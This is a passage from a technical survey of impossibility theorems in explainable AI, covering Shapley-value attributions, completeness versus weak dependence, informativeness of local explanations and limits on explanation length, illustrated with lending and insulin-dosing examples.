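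*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) alters the method to measure local change. It replaces the baseline with small random changes around the input and sets v(S) to the variance of the output when the features in S stay fixed. Shapley's formula then measures how much fixing each feature reduces the variance. The attributions add up to minus the total variance, so VARSHAP isn't complete in the sense of the theorem, but it satisfies the theorem's linearity condition when the random changes are independent. Gajewski and colleagues report that it did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data.

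VARSHAP can distinguish the flat lending model from the other two because the flat model's output doesn't vary near a rating of 6. But it can't distinguish the rising model from the falling one, because their slopes are 1 and −1 and small changes in the rating produce the same variance in both. VARSHAP therefore helps identify features that don't matter, but the applicant can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower her rating.

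*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends the subject from one model to several. Its main result is that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that some nearly duplicate others. Two equally accurate models may rely on different near-copies, such as x₁ and x₂ in the earlier example, so a ranking that is faithful to each model changes between them. As a remedy, the paper proposes combining attributions across models. Its survey of related work also lists a 2024 proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. If this refers to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, whose journal version appeared that year, it is a misreading, because SHAP has both properties and the theorem describes what follows from having them.

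### Completeness against weak dependence

The rising model in the lending example shows another drawback of completeness. Between ratings of 2 and 7, one more rating point always raises the score by one. Yet the attribution changes sign, from −1 at a rating of 4 to 1 at a rating of 6, because completeness requires it to change with the score.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no attribution method for models made of linear pieces can in general be both complete and weakly dependent. Weak dependence requires the attributions to depend only on the slopes and intercept (the constant term) of the piece containing the input, so they stay the same within each piece. The gradient satisfies this requirement.

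Completeness here is broader than usual. It requires only that someone who knows the attributions and the input can recover the output, so the attributions don't have to add up to anything in particular. For example, a list of slopes is complete in this sense for a linear model without an intercept, because multiplying each slope by its feature and adding the results gives the output.

The proof uses the fact that each linear piece with n features has n + 1 parameters (n slopes and one intercept) but only n attributions. For example, near a rating of 6, the falling model is 12 minus the rating, so a single attribution has to represent both the slope of −1 and the intercept of 12. Some pairs of different pieces must therefore share the same attributions. No one can recover both functions from the same attributions throughout a region, so completeness fails for at least one of them.

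The counting argument works only if attributions change continuously with the slopes and the intercept, an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret don't state. Otherwise, one could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, though the result couldn't be read as an importance score. They do note that the conflict disappears for ReLU networks without intercept terms and, when completeness refers to a baseline, for inputs on the same linear piece as the baseline.

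Their example of the conflict uses Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0). The model is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. (It is zero elsewhere, which doesn't affect the three inputs below.)

| Input | Slopes at the input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

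The first feature has three times the effect of the second at all three inputs, but Integrated Gradients ranks it lower at the input nearest the baseline, equal at the next, and higher at the farthest. The ranking changes because Integrated Gradients averages each feature's effect along the path from the baseline to the input. The second feature has more effect on the part of the path below 1, and that part is a larger share of a short path than of a long one.

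Bilodeau and colleagues note that their own theorem gives a stronger result for methods that are also linear. Such methods can't even be close to weakly dependent, because attributions that stayed nearly the same within each piece would reveal something about its slopes, and a user could then do better than guessing.

Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by reporting a number for each bias as well as each feature. A bias is a constant that a unit in a ReLU network adds to its input. The network's output is exactly the sum of each feature times the output's slope with respect to that feature, plus the sum of each bias times the output's slope with respect to that bias. These terms, the full gradients, recover the output and stay informative within each linear piece. But a large network has too many biases for anyone to read, so for images Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a single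 heat map called FullGrad. This map again has only one number per pixel, so the same conflict applies to it.

### How many games share the same Shapley values

The same kind of counting applies to removals. A set function for n features has 2ⁿ values, but there are only n Shapley values. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this difference to prove that Shapley values can be unreliable for ranking features.

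Because the Shapley value is linear, two set functions have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference has Shapley values of zero. The functions with Shapley values of zero form the null space, which has 2ⁿ − n dimensions for n features. Each is a weighted sum of a constant and functions that equal 1 when exactly one member of some group of two or more features is present, and 0 otherwise. When features are added in random order, the first member of the group raises such a function by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. Every member is equally likely to be first or second, so each one's average contribution is zero.

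For the insulin model, the null space has 8 − 3 = 5 dimensions. We can change the model by adding 2 to its output whenever exactly one of A and B is present.

| Signals present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Altered model | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

Both models have Shapley values of 1, 1 and 2. If a patient with all the signals loses signal A, the original model lowers the dose from 4 units to 3.5, while the altered one raises it to 5.5. The doctor can't determine even the direction of the change from the Shapley values alone.

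Li and colleagues state their theorem for rankings of features. They score an order by adding the features one at a time and summing the model's outputs after each step, so orders that raise the output early score higher. In the original insulin model, the best orders start with C, as expected from the Shapley values, and score 3 + 3.5 + 4 = 10.5. In the altered model, the order A, C, B scores 3.5 + 5.5 + 4 = 13, while C, A, B scores 12.5. The theorem covers every set function with at least three features. The possible orders can be divided into at least two groups so that, for any chosen group, adding a suitable function from the null space moves all the best orders into it without changing any Shapley value.

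They blame linearity for this, and give two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each game but the worst possible for their sum. Giving up linearity doesn't solve the counting problem, however, because any continuous rule that turns eight numbers into three must give the same list to some different tables. A nonlinear rule can only change which tables share a list, and it would be an improvement if fewer of the tables that matter in practice did.

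Li and colleagues tested this with rules that fit an additive function to all the patterns but measure errors differently. Minimizing squared errors gives the Banzhaf values. Using any higher power puts more weight on the largest errors and makes the rule nonlinear. They trained small sets of decision trees on 12 datasets and ranked the features for 100 inputs from each. Raising errors to the fifth power gave better average rankings than Banzhaf values on 11 of the 12 datasets, though by less than 2% on seven of those. No single method was best on all 12 datasets.

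## How far the results reach beyond feature attribution

Besides a list of weights, a hospital could explain a model to a doctor with a decision tree, a rule that holds for some patients, the most similar case with a different dose, or a paragraph written by a language model. The proof of the Impossible Trinity doesn't use weights, so the theorem applies unchanged to some of these explanations. Later papers prove separate limits for others, using different standards for what makes an explanation worth having.

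### What the trinity covers

The theorem covers every method that returns a function from a fixed class G with the same inputs as the model. This includes decision trees, and also plain-English explanations if a reader can work out what the model would output for each input. Suppose G consists of the decision trees with at most seven leaves. In the insulin table, any two patterns that differ in one signal get different doses, so an exact tree needs a separate leaf for each of the eight patterns. A method that returns trees from G therefore can't be both consistent and efficient, although the pairwise formula for the same table is exact and fairly easy to read.

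The theorem does not apply to a rule that states where it is valid. For the patient with all three signals, one such rule is "if A and C are present, the dose is at least 3.5 units, with or without B". It makes no claim about patients who lack A or C, so another patient can get a different rule without contradiction. SHAP's two formulas, by contrast, contradict each other when both are applied to the same patient. If the rules together have to cover every patient, they form a single function, and the theorem applies again if G limits the number of rules.

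A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter the output, such as "without A, the dose would be 3.5 units". This gives the model's output for one other pattern but not for the remaining six. The theorem's definitions of consistency and efficiency don't apply to such an explanation because it isn't a function on all eight patterns.

### Explanations that mention absent features

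Universal consistency lets an explanation of "I am happy" refer to the word "very", which is absent from the sentence. Zhang and colleagues suspect that achieving it will require something as powerful as a foundation model, a large general-purpose model.

The paper leaves the problem open, but its proof settles part of it. If an explanation may refer to any word, we can treat it as a function on all sentences instead of the eight patterns of kept and removed words in "I am happy". Consistency then requires one function for all sentences, and efficiency requires that function to match the network on every one, so the network has to belong to G. Adding inputs can't remove an existing conflict, but it can create a new one. An additive formula might happen to fit the eight patterns, but inserting just one word from a 10,000-word vocabulary into this sentence gives up to 40,000 more sentences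 that the formula would have to fit. A weaker version, in which the explanation has to be right only about a few likely insertions, might still be achievable.

### A language model as its own explanation

Zhang and colleagues state a proposition about an infinitely large, perfectly truthful language model f with zero loss. The proposition counts f as its own interpretation, which puts f in G. They justify calling f interpretable by citing their definition of truthfulness, but their definition of "interpretable" requires membership in G.

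Truthfulness can't replace membership in G, because it is defined only for explanations already in G. If a network outside the readable subspace is used to explain itself, the truthful gap is negative, because the network's error is zero and the gap subtracts from this the smallest error any readable function can achieve. One could instead compare only the readable coefficients, but then every network would be truthful about itself, including the film-review classifier that needed explaining.

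The assumption of zero loss also fails for ordinary text, since it would require every passage to have only one possible continuation.

The proposition is more appealing if the model describes itself in words. Zhang and colleagues regard chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as such an explanation, though they add that current models are not always consistent or truthful. A perfectly truthful model would answer every what-if question about itself correctly, but the doctor in the insulin story wanted an explanation from which to predict the second patient's result without asking the system. That system had also reported its outputs correctly, 4 units for one patient and 3 for the other. A text that makes such predictions possible describes a function, so the theorem applies with G as the set of functions that readable texts can describe.

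### No free lunch for local approximation

People who use LIME want a formula g that fits the model f near a given input, and don't expect it to fit everywhere. The no-free-lunch theorem of Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju shows that there is another neighbourhood where the worst error of g is at least d(f, G), the distance from f to the class G. By the definition of this distance, g has an error of at least d(f, G) at some input, so its worst error is at least that large in any neighbourhood containing that input.

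The distance between the insulin model and the closest additive formula is half a unit. The formula 2 + 0.5A + 0.5B + C, which is exact when at most one signal is missing, is off by 2 units for the patient with no signals.

The theorem doesn't specify how far away the bad neighbourhood is, so that neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody asks about. The theorem also concerns a single g. A method that fits a new formula in the new neighbourhood may have no error there, but it is no longer consistent.

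### Whether an explanation rules anything out

The explanation "4 units, whatever the signals" is readable and exactly right for the patient with all three signals, but a doctor who has already seen the dose learns nothing from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define usefulness in a way that excludes such explanations. They assume the user knows the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its output at the input x₀. The candidates are the functions in that class that give the same output at x₀. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one candidate, and informative if the remaining candidates have a lower Rademacher complexity than the full set of candidates.

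Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. One draws n inputs x₁, …, xₙ from the data and tosses a coin for each to get a label σ of 1 or −1. The complexity is the average, over many such draws, of

max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

The lender's model with n = 1 is a small example. Ratings of 2, 6 and 10 are equally common, and the applicant has a rating of 6 and a score of 6. If she knows that the score is a straight-line function of the rating, with a slope between −1 and 1, the complexity is 8/3. Once the lender tells her the slope, only one function is left, and the complexity falls to zero. If she instead knows only that the score is a smooth function with values between 0 and 12, the complexity is 4. Learning the slope at 6 doesn't reduce it, because a smooth function can have any slope there and still take any values in the range at 2 and 10.

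Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with small slopes and little curvature |
| SHAP (marginal rule) | any decision tree | a decision tree of small depth |
| Anchor | any decision tree | a decision tree of small depth |
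| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | a function with a limit on its steepness |

An anchor consists of a rule that defines a box around the input and the rule's precision, which is the share of points in the box that have the same label as the input.

Tiny departures from linearity are enough to make a gradient uninformative. If a model is known to be linear, its gradient and one output determine it. But if it is only known to stay within ε of a linear function, the gradient may tell us much less, however small ε > 0 is. For any random labels, the candidate that fits them best can be bent in a tiny region around x₀ until it has the reported gradient, without changing its values at the sampled inputs. The reported gradient therefore doesn't reduce the candidates' ability to fit random labels.

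This is a failure of the gradient more than of local explanation in general. In the lender's case, someone who knows that the score is within ε of a straight line can estimate the line's slope to within ε by subtracting the score at a rating of 5 from the score at a rating of 7 and dividing by 2.

SHAP's failure for deep trees has a similar cause. With a single feature, the attribution fixes only the average output. If ratings vary continuously, a deep tree can match the random labels on very thin slices of the range and use the rest to get the right average, but it can't do this if the data contain only the three ratings above. An attribution of 1 then requires the scores at 2 and 10 to add up to 9, which lowers the complexity from 4 to 3. Günther and colleagues often assume that the data have a density, and the example shows that this assumption can matter for features with few possible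 values, such as the number of past crimes.

Counterfactuals and anchors can also guarantee the label across a whole region. A strong counterfactual is the nearest input with a different label, so every closer input must have the same label as x₀. That limits how well the candidates can fit random labels near x₀, so strong counterfactuals are informative even about differentiable functions. The negative result therefore has to concern weak counterfactuals, which can be any input with a different label and are what practical algorithms usually return. An anchor with a precision of 1 likewise fixes the label throughout its box, but with a precision of 0.95, a deep enough tree can put the exceptions exactly where they are needed to fit the random labels.

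Whether an explanation counts as informative depends on what the user knows, although the paper's title suggests that the explained function has to be simple. A gradient is uninformative even for a linear model if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. A developer can therefore make an explanation informative without changing the model, by disclosing a limit on the model's steepness or by guaranteeing that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues recommend both. They doubt that current local methods alone could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which they cite as establishing a right to an explanation.

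Calling uninformative explanations meaningless goes too far. Rademacher complexity measures behaviour across the data, so a fact about an arbitrarily small neighbourhood doesn't count as informative. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that the gradient shows whether a small enough change in a feature would affect the output, and an applicant may care only about that.

### Explanations as short programs

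Rao counts a function as interpretable if some program of at most k bits computes it. His version of the trinity argument, the complexity gap theorem, guarantees that an explanation with a much shorter program than the model's differs from the model for some input, but it doesn't establish how large or how common the differences are. Rao's lower bound on the worst error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. That difference is a wrong answer for a yes-or-no model, but there is no smallest difference for a model that outputs a real number, such as a dose, so the bound is zero.

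Rao also claims that the average error must be positive, and his proof extends this to data in which some possible inputs never occur. That can't be right in general, because a model may follow a simple rule on every input that occurs in practice and behave erratically elsewhere. The shortest program that reproduces such a model exactly is long, but a short program has an average error of zero on the inputs that occur. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post about Rao's paper, makes this point with a model that classifies retinal scans. A simple explanation could agree with the model on every realistic scan and differ only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. The post adds that such an explanation may mislead if the inputs change, for example when a hospital buys a new sensor or admits a different group of patients.

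Rao tries to quantify the error for a random yes-or-no function of n binary features. He claims that, with high probability, every program of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. That limit is too high, because a program of about 0.6 × 2ⁿ bits could store the correct answers for 60% of the inputs and use whichever answer is more common among the rest, so it would be wrong for at most 20%. Rao's argument works for programs of up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. With ten features, at least 99.9% of all functions have no program of 173 bits or fewer that is right for more than three quarters of the inputs. Trained networks aren't random functions, though, so this is weak evidence about any of them.

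Rao's results on smooth functions are meant to be closer to practice. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of distance, one can divide the input space into small cubes and store one output for each. With L = 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, this takes 64 cubes for two features and about a trillion for ten. These counts are only upper limits on how large an explanation must be. Rao also claims a lower limit for every such function, but a linear function also meets the condition, and a short program can compute it exactly.

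He concludes that local explanations are far shorter, since their length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood and δ is the allowed error. This is true for a radius of at most δ/L, because the explanation can repeat the model's output at x₀, but such an explanation is trivial by the definition of Günther and colleagues. For a larger radius, the proof again divides the neighbourhood into small regions with one output each, but its length count omits the bits needed to store those outputs.

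Rao argues in his final theorem that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The complexity gap alone supports only the weaker claim that the error can't be exactly zero everywhere.

### The quadrilemma

The trinity and Rao's theorem take the model as given. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask whether a good model could also be easy to explain. They argue that four conditions can't all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Since nobody has a satisfactory definition of "interpretable", they require only that the explanation be short, which they treat as a necessary condition for interpretability.

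Their main result is an inequality about a model that gives output y the probability Q(y|x) for input x:

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

The model's loss is −log Q(y|x), which is small when the model gives the right output a high probability. The explanation e is a text of |e| characters at up to L bits each. It is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate the model's probabilities from it to any precision. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. Averaging over the environment gives the quadrilemma, which is that the explanation has to be long if the right outputs take many bits to describe and the loss is low.

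The inequality follows from a compression argument. Anyone with the explanation can calculate the probability Q(y|x) of each output y and use a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for y then takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation, a marker for where it ends, and the codeword together form a program that produces y from x, so their total length can't be much less than C(y|x). The logarithmic term in the inequality accounts for the length of the marker.

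Suppose the right answer to a question takes 10,000 bits to describe and the model's loss is 1,000 bits. The explanation then needs about 9,000 bits, or roughly 1,300 characters of plain text. A person can read that in about a minute.

The bound is this weak because a program can always produce y by storing it in full. C(y|x) is therefore never much larger than the length of the output, so the inequality can't force the explanation for one input to be much longer than the answer it explains, and it implies almost nothing for a model that answers yes or no. Suzuki and Wang point out that the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 56 billion bits at 8 bits each, while a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. The weights are therefore too long to be a readable explanation, but the inequality doesn't imply that every faithful explanation must be nearly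 as long.

The inequality yields more when it is applied to many inputs at once. If a model makes a million loan decisions correctly, and no description of those decisions is shorter than a million bits, then a single explanation that reproduces all of them also needs about a million bits.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that no short program can produce good text, since no program did before large language models. They also ignore computing time, so an explanation counts as faithful even if computing its predictions would take centuries.

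Their result also covers explanations of how a network works inside, because the same inequality applies if one appends the values of the network's internal units to its output. They describe the earlier Impossible Trinity result as confined to removal-based explanations, although its proof doesn't need removal.

### What changes if an explanation only has to be close

These theorems use different standards, and an explanation can meet one and fail another. The parity of ten features has a very short program, but no polynomial of degree nine can represent it. A formula with 1,000 patternless weights of 32 bits each can be additive, but it has no program much shorter than 32,000 bits. A network's full list of weights is as informative as an explanation can be, since it leaves only one candidate, but nobody could read it. The explanation "0 units for every patient" is additive and short, but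 it is trivial because it is the same whatever the model does.

| Result | What an explanation has to be | If a small error is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Trinity | a function in G | the conflict remains only if f is further from G than the error allowed |
| Complexity gap | a program of at most k bits | the conflict may disappear, except for most random functions |
| Quadrilemma | a short text | a short text must still predict poorly in a complex environment |
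| Informativeness | a statement that lowers the complexity of the candidates | the negative results remain |

If the trinity is relaxed to allow some error at every input, a single function from G can be close enough everywhere exactly when d(f, G), the distance in the no-free-lunch theorem, is no larger than the error allowed. A doctor who can accept doses that are off by half a unit can use 0.5 + A + B + 2C for all eight patterns, but no additive formula keeps the error within a quarter of a unit. The choice of G still matters, because adding the pairwise terms reduces the distance to zero.

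The quadrilemma also constrains explanations that aren't completely faithful to the model. Any explanation that determines a set of probabilities is completely faithful to those probabilities, even if they aren't quite the model's, so the inequality applies to the explanation's own predictions. In the example with 10,000 bits, a 1,000-bit explanation must have a loss of about 9,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for the model. The explanation may still get the model's main tendencies right, but it can't come close to the model's performance on that question.

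Making an explanation vaguer can't make it more informative. If a lender reports that the slope is between 0.9 and 1.1 instead of exactly 1, more candidates fit the report. So if an exact report is uninformative, an approximate version of it is too. The positive results may not hold for approximate reports, because a vague enough report rules out no candidates.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it don't together justify a claim about how the world works. The model can match the world's outcomes, and the explanation can match the model, even if the model reaches those outcomes in a different way than the world does. For example, the pairwise insulin formula is exact, and in it signal C adds less to the dose when A is present. A researcher could take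 this as a hypothesis about diabetes, but would need other evidence, such as a trial, to find out whether patients' bodies work that way.
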